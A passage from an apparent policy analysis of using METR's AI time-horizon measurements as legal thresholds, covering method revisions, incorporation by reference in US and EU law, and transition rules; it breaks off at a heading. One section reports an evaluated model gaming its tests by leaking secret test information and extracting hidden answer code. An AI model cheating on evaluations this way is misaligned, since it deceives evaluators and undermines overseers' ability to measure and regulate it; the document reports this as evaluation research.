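The same idea can deal with a legislature that ignores its agency's advice. When the United States closed military bases after the Cold War, an independent commission listed them, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within a set period. Under SB 53, by contrast, the department's recommendations have no effect unless the Legislature acts. California could instead let a recommended trigger take effect after 60 days unless legislators passed a law against it, and still require a vote for any recommendation that would raise a cap.

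## Writing an outside body's measurement method into law

A legal threshold set in hours needs an agreed method for measuring a model's time horizon. METR has the longest record of results, so a legislature would probably cite METR's method instead of designing its own test. Lawyers call giving an outside document legal force by citing it "incorporation by reference". But METR keeps changing its method, and a change can move a model across the threshold even if neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

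### Static and dynamic references

A static reference cites one dated version of a document. If a statute set a threshold of 40 hours "as measured by METR's method of January 2026", that version would still apply after METR replaced it. A dynamic reference cites whatever version is current, so each revision changes the law as soon as METR publishes it.

With a static reference, legislators know what they are voting for and developers know which test they face, but the test becomes outdated. METR's January 2026 version is unreliable above 16 hours, so a regulator could not enforce a 40-hour threshold with it. Tasks can also leak into training data, and the software that runs them falls out of use.

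A dynamic reference avoids those problems but lets a private organisation change who has legal duties, possibly without meaning to.

### The revision of January 2026

Changing the measurement method can have a large effect, as METR's January 2026 revision shows. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, generally because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved its tests to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, and then remeasured some existing models.

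| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |

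Suppose a law had set a threshold of 180 minutes. With a static reference to the old version, GPT-5 would have stayed below it. With a dynamic reference, the law would have started to cover GPT-5 in January 2026, five months after its release. The confidence intervals for both estimates include 180 minutes, so neither estimate establishes which side of the threshold GPT-5 was on.

Pegging the threshold to the frontier would not have helped, because the revision changed models' horizons by different proportions. A threshold set at half of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have risen from 145 minutes in the old version to 160 in the new one, and GPT-5 would again have moved from below it to above it.

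METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considered the better task set worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is reasonable for researchers following a trend, but under a dynamic reference the same change would also change what the law covers.

The move to new software, Inspect, had a smaller effect overall, though it mattered for some models. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was random variation between runs. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with Inspect in METR's comparison, and 121 in its main results. A law with a two-hour threshold would have covered o3 only under the 121-minute result.

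METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It left out the other 19 because some were no longer public, some needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. At first, a dynamic law would have had no current figure for those 19 models.

### Correcting an error

METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, raises a different problem. METR explains that its curve-fitting formula had included a penalty on steep curves:

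quantity maximised = fit to the results − penalty proportional to β²

The penalty on β, the steepness of each curve, made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty could have reduced a model's horizon from ten hours to eight.

A static reference to METR's code would have made this mistake part of the law. If the law had instead cited a description of the correct formula, a regulator could have applied the formula properly. A statute can address this problem by letting the regulator correct errors in carrying out a method without letting it change the method.

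That distinction is harder to apply to improvements. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve and found that giving every model's curve the same steepness best predicted results on unseen tasks. Its figures imply that this version would put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours instead of 12. Replacing the old curve would change the model's estimate more than the March correction did, even though the old curve was not exactly an error.

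Other improvements are likely. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as new tests include longer tasks. A regulator could publish these plots with each decision, but they would have no legal weight under a statute based only on the horizon figure.

### How the treatment of cheating can decide the result

The scoring rules matter as much as the tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

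METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the horizon once with those attempts discarded and once with them counted as successes. The table compares the results with thresholds of a working day, week and month.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Above 8 hours? | Above 40 hours? | Above 167 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | Yes | No | No |
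| Discarded | 71 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest was nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

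Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Under a cap, it also makes a model that is often caught cheating more likely to be legal, because the model's measured horizon is shorter. Counting the attempt as a success treats finding an answer as equivalent to doing the work.

METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A legal method would therefore have to fix the instructions, define cheating and name who decides disputed cases. It would also need a rule for tests that give no reliable result. For a trigger, the regulator could treat the model as above the threshold until someone produced a more reliable test, but under a cap the same rule would keep a possibly legal model off the market.

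METR still judged, from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A regulator could do the same only if the statute allowed evidence other than the measured horizon.

### What METR is willing to provide

If a law covered only models that METR had measured above 40 hours, it would not cover a more capable model that METR had not tested. METR has limited capacity and does not promise comprehensive coverage. It gives priority to evaluations used to assess risks from autonomous AI, but also tests some models for research or out of curiosity. It may skip a release entirely, and in May 2026 it listed major models without horizons.

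METR also depends on developers for access to unreleased models and private information. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

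Developers can also restrict the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders could not fully check its reasoning. A statute could require developers to give the regulator such evidence even if they kept it from the public.

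METR did not design the method to judge individual models, either. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that the most important results were the long-run growth rate and the projected date of a one-month horizon, not any particular model's exact horizon. The author had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but a regulator applying a five-hour threshold would have to decide whether it was above or below five.

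### Fixed editions in US federal rules

US federal agencies can generally use only static references in their regulations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the approval of an outside publication covers one edition and excludes later revisions. Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) explains that to use a changed publication, an agency must publish notice of the change. A rule that cited METR's January version would therefore not have automatically included the November update.

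The publication must also be reasonably available to the people it affects. *When will the Director approve a publication?*, a section of eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires the agency to file the publication with the Office of the Federal Register. The regulations in eCFR also require the rule to state where people can examine copies and how they can obtain them "with maximum convenience to the user".

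A private set of tasks could not meet these conditions, and about 85% of METR's tasks are private. An agency could incorporate a public document that explained how to choose, time and score tasks, and leave the tasks themselves out of the rule. But such a document would not keep the results from changing. The January revision kept the same basic method, and GPT-5's horizon still rose by 55%.

### Private bodies and legislative power in the United States

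Congress can put a dynamic reference directly into a statute, but the Constitution limits how much power it can give to private organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* traces this limit to *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers in a region set terms binding on the others.

The Court allowed a more limited private role in its June 2025 ruling on the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) telephone charge, which a private company helps to calculate. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the holding rested partly on the FCC keeping all decision-making authority and using the company only for non-binding advice. The law firm Weil (2025) notes that the company remained "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, and Inside Global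 Tech (2025) reports that the Court considered it to be "just doing arithmetic".

METR exercises judgment when it selects tasks, estimates how long they take humans and decides which runs involve cheating. The safest arrangement would be for METR to recommend a result that an agency could adopt, change or reject. The agency could hardly make that decision without seeing the secret tasks and the records of the runs, so METR would have to share them in confidence.

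State constitutions can be stricter. The closest precedent is a 1996 Pennsylvania law that combined a fixed threshold with a changing measurement method. It let employers limit an injured worker's benefits to 500 weeks if the worker's impairment was below 50%. Doctors had to measure impairment with the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA), a private professional body. The fourth edition was current when the law passed, and the AMA later issued a fifth and a sixth. Workers were always assessed under the newest edition, while the threshold stayed at 50% (WorkCompWriter, 2019).

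Mary Ann Protz, a school employee with a knee injury, challenged the law after receiving a 10% rating under the sixth edition. A lower court sent the case back for a new assessment under the fourth edition, according to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Court Rules Section of State Workers’ Comp Act Unconstitutional* (2017). In 2017, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court instead struck down the whole provision. It ruled that the legislature had unconstitutionally handed over control of policy, according to Justia's *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board (majority)*.

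The legislature replaced it in 2018 with a static reference to one printing of the sixth edition, and lowered the threshold from 50% to 35% in the same law. A state court upheld the law in 2019.

Not every tribunal has followed *Protz*. A federal law on injured maritime workers also uses the AMA's "most recent" guide for some claims. LexisNexis (2021) reports that the Benefits Review Board, an appeals body in the US Labor Department, found no unconstitutional delegation because Congress had clearly understood that the guide would change. A dynamic reference to METR's method might therefore be upheld under federal law but struck down in Pennsylvania. It would be particularly vulnerable to challenge in a cap, where a change in the method could ban a finished product.

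### Harmonised standards and the Meroni doctrine in the EU

The EU often relies on harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. When the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding law. The reference is normally to a dated version, and a revised standard gives no such presumption until the Commission publishes a new reference.

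The AI Act extends this system to general-purpose models, but it would not be a natural way to set a threshold in hours. A harmonised standard helps a company show that it has met a duty, whereas a threshold determines whether the company has that duty. METR is also not one of the three recognised European standards bodies, so one of them would have to adopt its method. To follow the standard, companies would need to know its requirements in advance, but it could describe how to build and run a test without including the secret tasks.

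A delegated act could write the method into the AI Act's criteria more directly. The Meroni doctrine would then limit METR's role. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in *Meroni* that the European Coal and Steel Community's executive could not give private bodies broad discretion over a scheme for subsidising scrap metal. The executive could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and it had to supervise their use. The Court allowed EU agencies somewhat more freedom in a 2014 case about the European Securities and Markets Authority, but METR is a private American organisation.

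Running a specified set of tasks looks like an executive job, but deciding which tasks represent a 40-hour project involves much more discretion because the choice affects which models the law covers. Under *Meroni*, the Commission should therefore approve each version of the task set and be able to inspect the secret tasks. The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which is a more suitable role for an organisation like METR.

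### Access to standards in the EU

The *James Elliott* judgment of 2016 arose from a dispute over crushed rock in a Dublin youth centre, which was damaged when pyrite in the rock swelled. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. The Court of Justice ruled that the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, and that the Court could interpret it.

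If a harmonised standard defined the time-horizon test, judges might have to interpret its definition of cheating. They would need access to the relevant tasks and runs to apply that definition to a disputed result. The test could legally be kept secret only if courts could examine the evidence confidentially.

In the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment of March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel, because they formed part of EU law and people needed to be able to learn what that law required of them. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for the standards, and the Commission had refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

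By the same reasoning, the public should be able to read the rules for measuring a time horizon, but its right to see the tasks is less certain. A toy maker needs a safety standard to design a compliant toy, but a developer can know what the test measures without seeing the exact tasks. Disclosing the tasks would also damage the test, which is not a problem for a toy standard. A court might accept these differences as a reason to keep the tasks private, but *Public.Resource.Org* did not decide the point.

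EU tobacco law is a closer comparison, since it limits each cigarette's tar emissions to 10 milligrams and requires companies to measure them with a private international standard. Campaigners argued that this method understated what people inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover ventilation holes that stay open on the testing machine. In 2022 the Court upheld the use of the standard. It ruled that a standard the EU had not published could bind companies with access to it, but not the general public. Developers without access to METR's tasks could argue that this reasoning does not apply to them.

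### Keeping the tasks secret

The best way to satisfy both legal systems is probably to publish the test's rules but keep its tasks secret, as examiners do with exam questions. The law would set out the kinds of task, the timing method, the scoring rules and some examples. The regulator would let independent reviewers inspect the secret tasks and give developers a confidential way to challenge a result. It could publish old tasks after replacing them.

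Companies may still object when a secret calculation determines a legal duty. The US Federal Reserve uses annual stress tests to set part of large banks' capital requirements. For years it did not fully disclose its models, partly because banks might tailor their business to them. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments.

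Keeping test tasks secret still has a practical purpose. When METR excluded public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from almost 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the ones that most affected the estimate. The model may be unusually good at that kind of work. But five tasks with public solutions would largely have determined whether the model exceeded an eight-hour threshold, and a regulator would have struggled to rule out contamination completely.

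### Freezing a version until an expiry date

One remedy is a static reference that expires. The regulator would keep a sealed copy of the tasks, software and scoring rules, and use it for every model until a set date. This gives developers a stable test and prevents an outside organisation from changing the law unexpectedly.

METR released major versions in March 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, about ten months apart. At that pace, a two-year freeze would miss at least two updates, and a one-year freeze would usually miss one. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that relevant capabilities were "getting harder to measure", which may make long freezes riskier.

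The law also needs a rule for when the old version of the measurement method is due to end. If that version stopped applying, a cap would be unenforceable until somebody approved a replacement. Letting the old version continue for caps would avoid this gap, provided it could still measure horizons near the threshold.

### Letting an agency adopt each version

A second remedy is to have an agency review each new version of the method before it takes legal effect. This fits the American and European limits on private power, because METR would propose the method and a public body would decide whether to adopt it. The agency could also reject a version that introduced an error or moved too many models across the threshold without a good reason.

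The drawback is delay. If a new version appears every ten months and approval takes a year, the agency will always be behind. The statute could reduce this delay by giving the agency 60 days to check a new version against published criteria, and requiring the full approval process only if the version changed the meaning of the threshold.

The agency would also have to decide whether to change the threshold. Adopting the January version without adjusting a three-hour threshold would have brought GPT-5 under the law. Pennsylvania's legislature faced a similar decision when it specified the edition of the AMA guide and lowered its own threshold.

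### Linking old and new versions

A third remedy is to adjust the threshold so that it has roughly the same effect under the new method. Statisticians do something similar with price indices. When they change the basket of goods, they measure prices with both baskets for the same period and link the two series, so that the change of basket does not look like inflation.

For time horizons, the regulator would measure the same models with both versions and use the average ratio between the results:

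new threshold = old threshold × geometric mean of (new horizon / old horizon)

METR did a simpler version of this when it "stitched" its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to its new estimates for later models. That was enough to calculate a long-run trend, but METR did not adjust the level of either series.

With METR's published figures, the formula gives different results depending on which models are used. The table converts a three-hour threshold from the old version to the new one.

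| Models used for the link | Average ratio | New threshold | Is GPT-5 covered at 214 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.96 | 173 minutes | Yes |
| The five released in 2025 | 1.23 | 221 minutes | No |
| o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.30 | 234 minutes | No |
| o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.19 | 215 minutes | No, by one minute |

The revision lowered short horizons and raised long ones, so models close to the threshold give the best link between the old and new scales. The two GPT-4 versions have horizons of a few minutes, so they are of little use for estimating how the scale changed around three hours. But using only nearby models leaves few measurements, each with a wide confidence interval. The law should specify in advance how to choose the models, because otherwise a company whose model is near the threshold could argue for whichever set exempted it.

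The regulator would also need continued access to those models. METR could not re-estimate some models it had measured earlier because they were no longer public. A statute could require developers to keep a few reference models available for testing. Another option is to keep a core of unchanged tasks in every version, as exam boards do to compare exams from different years. METR's January revision left about 102 of its original 170 tasks unchanged, which is enough to try this, though the core would need more long tasks as models improved.

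Small errors can compound with each link. If each link set the threshold 10% too high, the threshold would be 33% too high after three revisions. Using the same reference models at each revision, where possible, would limit the error.

Linking is most useful when a legislature chose a number because of the models it covered at the time. If the legislature wanted a three-hour trigger to cover Claude Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5, a linked threshold of 221 minutes would preserve that result. Linking is less suitable when the number describes a real amount of work. Suppose a legislature bans models that can complete a month-long project, and better measurements show that METR's supposed 167-hour tasks take 100 hours. Keeping the number at 167 hours would preserve the law's meaning, whereas linking would perpetuate the mistaken coverage.

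A law should also say what happens if METR stops publishing time horizons. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly advises people who tie contracts to its price index to plan for missing data or a discontinued series. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, could help a regulator connect METR's last results to a replacement. But it measures general capability rather than task length, so an agency would have to approve the conversion and explain how uncertain it is.

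## Existing models, grace periods and notice when a threshold changes

When a threshold changes, the law needs a rule for models that developers have already released or are still training. Pegged and scheduled thresholds normally only rise, which frees existing models from duties. An agency can also lower a threshold, which extends the law to models it did not cover when developers built them. The same problem arises when a regulator adopts a new version of the test, because some models' measured horizons change.

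### Lowering and raising a threshold

Suppose an agency lowers a threshold from 40 hours to 20. A developer whose 30-hour model has been on sale for a year would then have duties it never planned for. It can notify the regulator within weeks and improve its security within months, but it can no longer test the model during training. The law should excuse it from duties tied to a stage that has already finished, require it to disclose what it skipped, and apply the remaining duties after a grace period.

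The alternative is grandfathering, which leaves existing models under the old rule. Erben and colleagues expect that lowering a compute threshold could catch many older systems, and that regulators might then have to add a condition based on a model's development date. They think this would complicate the rules considerably. Exempting older models makes sense if the threshold is aimed at leading models, but much less sense if it is tied to a danger, since an old model with a 30-hour time horizon can do as much harm as a new one.

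Lowering a cap is harsher because the developer may have to withdraw a product that people use. A short wind-down period would let customers switch to another product, but a permanent exemption would defeat the purpose of the cap.

Raising a trigger frees some developers from duties, and the reason for raising it should determine which duties end. If an agency raises a trigger from 40 hours to 80 because 40-hour models have become ordinary, the developer of a 60-hour model can stop its yearly audits at once. The developer should still protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, because the model has not become safer. If the agency raises the trigger because it has found that 60-hour models pose little risk, all the duties can end. Raising a cap makes banned models legal, including finished ones that developers have held back, so several could reach the market on the same day.

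Companies need little notice when a threshold rises, since they have nothing to prepare. Long notice can do harm, because a company that knows a trigger will rise from 40 hours to 80 in three months can hold back a 60-hour model until then and avoid the tests.

A model still in training has no measured horizon, so its developer may not know whether a lower threshold will cover it. The simplest rule is to treat the model as new when it is released and excuse the developer only from duties that should have been met before then. If the law exempted every model whose training had already begun, a company could start a training run the day before the change and keep extending it.

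### How much the frontier grows during a delay

If a duty starts L months after an agency announces it, the frontier time horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of 2^(L/D), where D is the doubling time in months. L includes the lead time before the new threshold takes effect and any grace period after that. The table applies the formula to some typical delays, including three from the EU's AI Act.

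| Delay | Example | Growth if D = 3.6 months | Growth if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Notifying the Commission | 1.1-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 4 months | Marking AI-generated content, for older systems | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 12 months | A hypothetical one-year grace period | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | Older general-purpose models | 100-fold | 11-fold |

If a threshold is meant to cover leading models, a 12-month grace period for existing models is close to an exemption. At the recent rate of growth, a model at the frontier when the period began would have a time horizon a tenth as long as the frontier model's by the time its duties started, so the delay would matter little. The delay matters more if the threshold is tied to a danger, because the model could cause the same harm throughout those 12 months.

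Giving new models the same grace period would be a much larger concession, because developers could release models with horizons up to ten times longer before any of the duties applied.

### The AI Act's transition rules

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. *Article 111* gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before the duties began. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about two hours, was among the most capable of these older models. By November 2026, the frontier had reached about 40 hours. By August 2027, it would reach about 230 hours at the recent growth rate, or nearly 100 hours if it doubled every seven months.

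Newer models had no such delay, although the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover models that companies were training, or planning to train, on the day the duties began. Developers had two weeks to notify the Commission of any of these models that posed systemic risk, and those who expected trouble complying were to say how and when they would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

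The Commission does not require developers of older models to retrain them, or make them unlearn data, where this is not possible for actions already taken, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Developers must disclose and justify such gaps.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models unchanged. It gave companies with generative AI systems already on the market by August 2026 four more months to start marking their output as AI-generated. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, and kept an exemption for systems on the market before those dates.

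| Already on the market | Extra time | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, before 2 August 2025 | Two years | The deadline of 2 August 2027 |
| Generative systems, before 2 August 2026 | Four months, for marking output | The deadline of 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, before their duties begin | No general limit | A significant change in design, or August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities |

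The exemption for high-risk systems covers more than the units sold before the duties begin. The European Union explains in the recitals to the Omnibus that if a company sells one unit before then, it can go on selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change. If such a rule applied to AI models with a threshold in hours, a company that signed up one customer before the cut-off could add millions more later under the exemption.

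None of these provisions covers a later change in the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the Commission lowered it, the developer of a model released in 2026 could not rely on the 2027 deadline. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, so the developer of the 2026 model would seem to have two weeks, unless the act that lowered the threshold set a later date.

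The Act is also vague about how a model leaves the regime. If the Commission individually designated a model, the company can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 sets out no such procedure for a model covered because of its training compute. The developer of such a model can argue when notifying the Commission that it poses no systemic risk, but under the guidelines the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

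Advances at the frontier might themselves count as a new reason, since the guidelines do not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of capability. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it would help if it also specified that models between the old and new thresholds leave the regime on a set date, without a separate request for each.

### How much notice developers need

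Erben and colleagues advise regulators to consider developers' planning before changing a threshold, because training runs typically take two to six months. They want regulators to avoid surprising developers in the middle of a project unless extraordinary circumstances justify an emergency change.

Six months' notice would let almost every training run under way at the announcement finish before the new threshold applied. It would not cover a whole project, because developers plan their computing clusters three to 12 months before training. Covering both planning and training would require five to 18 months' notice. In 18 months, the frontier time horizon would grow 32-fold at the recent rate and sixfold at the older rate.

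The non-binding projections that Erben and colleagues suggest would work better for compute than for hours. The researchers would base the projected ranges for compute on growth of four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise to 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^26 after six months, a narrow enough range to plan around. Over the same period, a 40-hour threshold that followed the frontier would rise to between 72 and 127 hours, depending on whether horizons doubled every seven months or every 3.6. A company planning a model with a 100-hour horizon would not know whether the law would cover it.

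Emergency changes should be easier for a cap than for a trigger, because companies given six months' notice of a lower cap could release the models that worried the agency before it took effect. The main risk is that an agency calls every change an emergency. A domestic law could make emergency changes lapse unless a political body confirmed them, as MIRI's draft treaty does. It could allow somewhat longer than the treaty's 30 days to give the agency time to gather evidence.

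### Evidence from power plants and trucks

Environmental law has exempted existing equipment from some new rules for decades. The US Clean Air Act imposed strict pollution controls on new coal plants, but not on older ones unless a modification increased their emissions. Pollution control equipment for a new plant could cost more than $100 million. The Congressional Research Service (2003) explains that companies had built coal plants to last 30 to 40 years. By the early 1980s they could keep an old plant efficient by refurbishing it, which became more attractive than building a new one under the stricter rules. Some plants that had seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still running 45 years later.

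Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Still your grandfather's boiler* that the exemption raised a coal boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points and added about 800 hours of operation a year, or 9% of the year. The exempt boilers would have emitted a third less if the rules for new boilers had covered them. By a rough calculation, the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $65 billion of damage a year.

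Truck buyers reacted before new rules took effect. Using data from 1992 to 2003, Lam and Bausell (2007) found that heavy-truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before companies had to comply with new diesel standards. Operators may have been buying early to get cheaper engines, though Lam and Bausell thought other uncertainties might also have contributed. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, also found that sales jumped just before new standards and slumped afterwards. Smith and Lockridge (2007), in *2007 Truck Market*, report that industry analysts put early purchases ahead of the 2007 standards at around 55,000 trucks.

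The consultancy ERM (2022), however, found no effect on manufacturing jobs around four sets of standards between 2004 and 2014, and its models of production and sales generally did not support the idea of early buying. Three environmental groups with an interest in that result commissioned the work. Its findings may also differ from those of Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins because it included medium-sized trucks, while they studied only the heaviest class. Early buying of the heaviest trucks therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

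The coal evidence probably overstates the danger of exempting AI models that stay the same. A 40-year-old power plant can still sell electricity at the market price, but a leading AI model soon falls far behind the frontier, and few customers would keep using it just because it was exempt. The comparison is closer if a company can keep improving an exempt model, as a utility might refurbish an old plant.

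The truck evidence fits AI better because it concerns a single rush before a known date. An AI developer can rush more easily than a truck maker because it only has to release one model, not build thousands of vehicles. An early truck purchase puts an old type of engine on the road, but an early AI release may also mean that the developer skips some of its safety tests.

### Models released just before the cut-off

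Any cut-off date gives nearly identical models different compliance deadlines. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, a few weeks before the AI Act's duties began. If it offered the model in the EU from the start, it has until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off and would normally have had to comply at once. There is no evidence that xAI timed its release to gain the extra two years, but a company in its position could have done so.

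How much a company gains by rushing out a model before a threshold changes depends on what the threshold triggers and how long existing models are exempt. If it triggers only reporting and the grace period is six months, an early release saves a few months of paperwork, which is hardly worth launching an unfinished product. The gain is larger under a cap with permanent grandfathering, where an early release could determine whether the company may sell the model at all.

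A legislature can remove most of this reward by using the announcement date to decide which models count as existing. Suppose an agency announces in January that a trigger will fall from 40 hours to 20 in July, and gives existing models another year. If "existing" means released before the announcement, a company gains nothing by rushing out a 30-hour model in June, because its duties will begin in July anyway. The Clean Air Act's national standards similarly treat a plant as new if construction began after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the standard. An agency would still have to keep its plans confidential until the announcement, which is harder when it holds the regular reviews that help developers plan.

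Developers can reply that they relied on the old rule. A company may have spent more than $100 million on a training run because the finished model would have been legal. Frequent unexpected changes to the threshold would make such investments riskier, and companies might release models elsewhere. US agencies generally cannot make rules retroactive unless Congress expressly allows it, but a duty that applies only to future sales of an old model usually does not count as retroactive.

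A developer's reliance on the old threshold is a good reason to give it time to comply, but a weak reason to exempt its existing models permanently. A developer that has a year to arrange an audit loses little of its investment. The reliance argument is stronger under a cap, because the company may lose the whole product, but the public also has a stronger interest in keeping a dangerous model off the market. If the legislature thinks the loss unfair, compensating the company would be safer than exempting the model.

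Grandfathering is also unfair to newcomers. An established company could keep selling an exempt 30-hour model while a start-up with an equally capable one had to pay for tests. An end date for the exemption limits that advantage, and the AI Act sets one for general-purpose models.

### Old models that improve

An exempt model can become much more capable than the legislature expected if someone gives it better tools or trains it further. The law has to specify whether the model then stays exempt.

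In the EU, a high-risk system loses its exemption when its design changes significantly, but a general-purpose model keeps its extra time to comply, because the European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. A product released in 2026 could therefore have until August 2027 to comply if its developer built it from the pre-training run of a model that was on the market before August 2025. GPT-5 could also get the extra two years, depending on which pre-training run OpenAI used.

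A company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model can become responsible for the modification, usually if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that this seems to apply to older models changed after 2 August 2025. The original developer could make the same change and keep its extra time to comply. The one-third test is a poor guide to capability, since fine-tuning can greatly improve a model with far less compute.

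For a threshold in hours, the better test is whether the model's horizon has risen. A law could end the exemption once a model reaches twice the horizon it had at the cut-off. A smaller increase would be hard to distinguish from measurement error or the effect of a revised test. The regulator should compare each new version's horizon with the horizon at the cut-off, not with the previous version's. Otherwise a developer could make five improvements of 20% each, raising the horizon about 2.5-fold, without ending the exemption.

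Someone also has to retest exempt models. The developer could do this every six months and whenever it released a major new tool or a further-trained version of the model. For a model far below the threshold, an ordinary benchmark score would probably be enough.

### Open weights that nobody can recall

If a developer has published a model's weights, a lower cap cannot remove the copies that people have already downloaded. The law can stop the developer from distributing more copies and companies from selling access to the model, which would make it harder to find and use. But people who want to misuse the model are the least likely to delete their copies.

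A developer's duties have to reflect what it still controls. The European Union's new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images does this. If people get around a system's safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open source. The developer of an open-weight model covered by a lowered threshold could likewise test the model, publish the results and report incidents it learns about, even though it could no longer monitor every user.

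This allowance gives developers a reason to publish weights before a cap falls, since the model then stays in circulation whatever the law requires. Long notice is therefore riskier for open-weight models than for models developers run on their own computers. An agency could stop new open-weight releases above the proposed cap as soon as it announced the change, while letting companies keep selling access to other models until the change took effect.

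A cap on open-weight models also needs a safety margin from the start, because others can improve a model after its release. Ho and colleagues' formulas imply that later improvements multiply a model's horizon by 2.7 to 6.4. If so, to keep an open-weight model below 167 hours, a developer would have to release it with a horizon of no more than 26 to 62 hours.

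## The designs applied to the models of 2025 and 2026

Applying the same hypothetical statute to released models shows how much the three designs differ. The statute comes into force on 1 March 2025. It requires the developer of any model above a threshold to notify a regulator and pay for an outside security test every year, for as long as the model stays above the threshold. A model counts from the month its developer first makes it available to anyone outside the company. The results are illustrative and should not be read as a forecast.

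The statute has three versions, all using 50% horizons:

- **Fixed:** the threshold is 8 hours.
- **Pegged:** the threshold is half the longest horizon of any released model, recalculated every 1 March and 1 September.
- **Agency-revised:** the threshold starts at 8 hours. An agency reviews it every March, and a new number takes effect six months later.

All three are triggers. A cap would have changed the record itself, because developers could not have released some of the models in it.

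### The record

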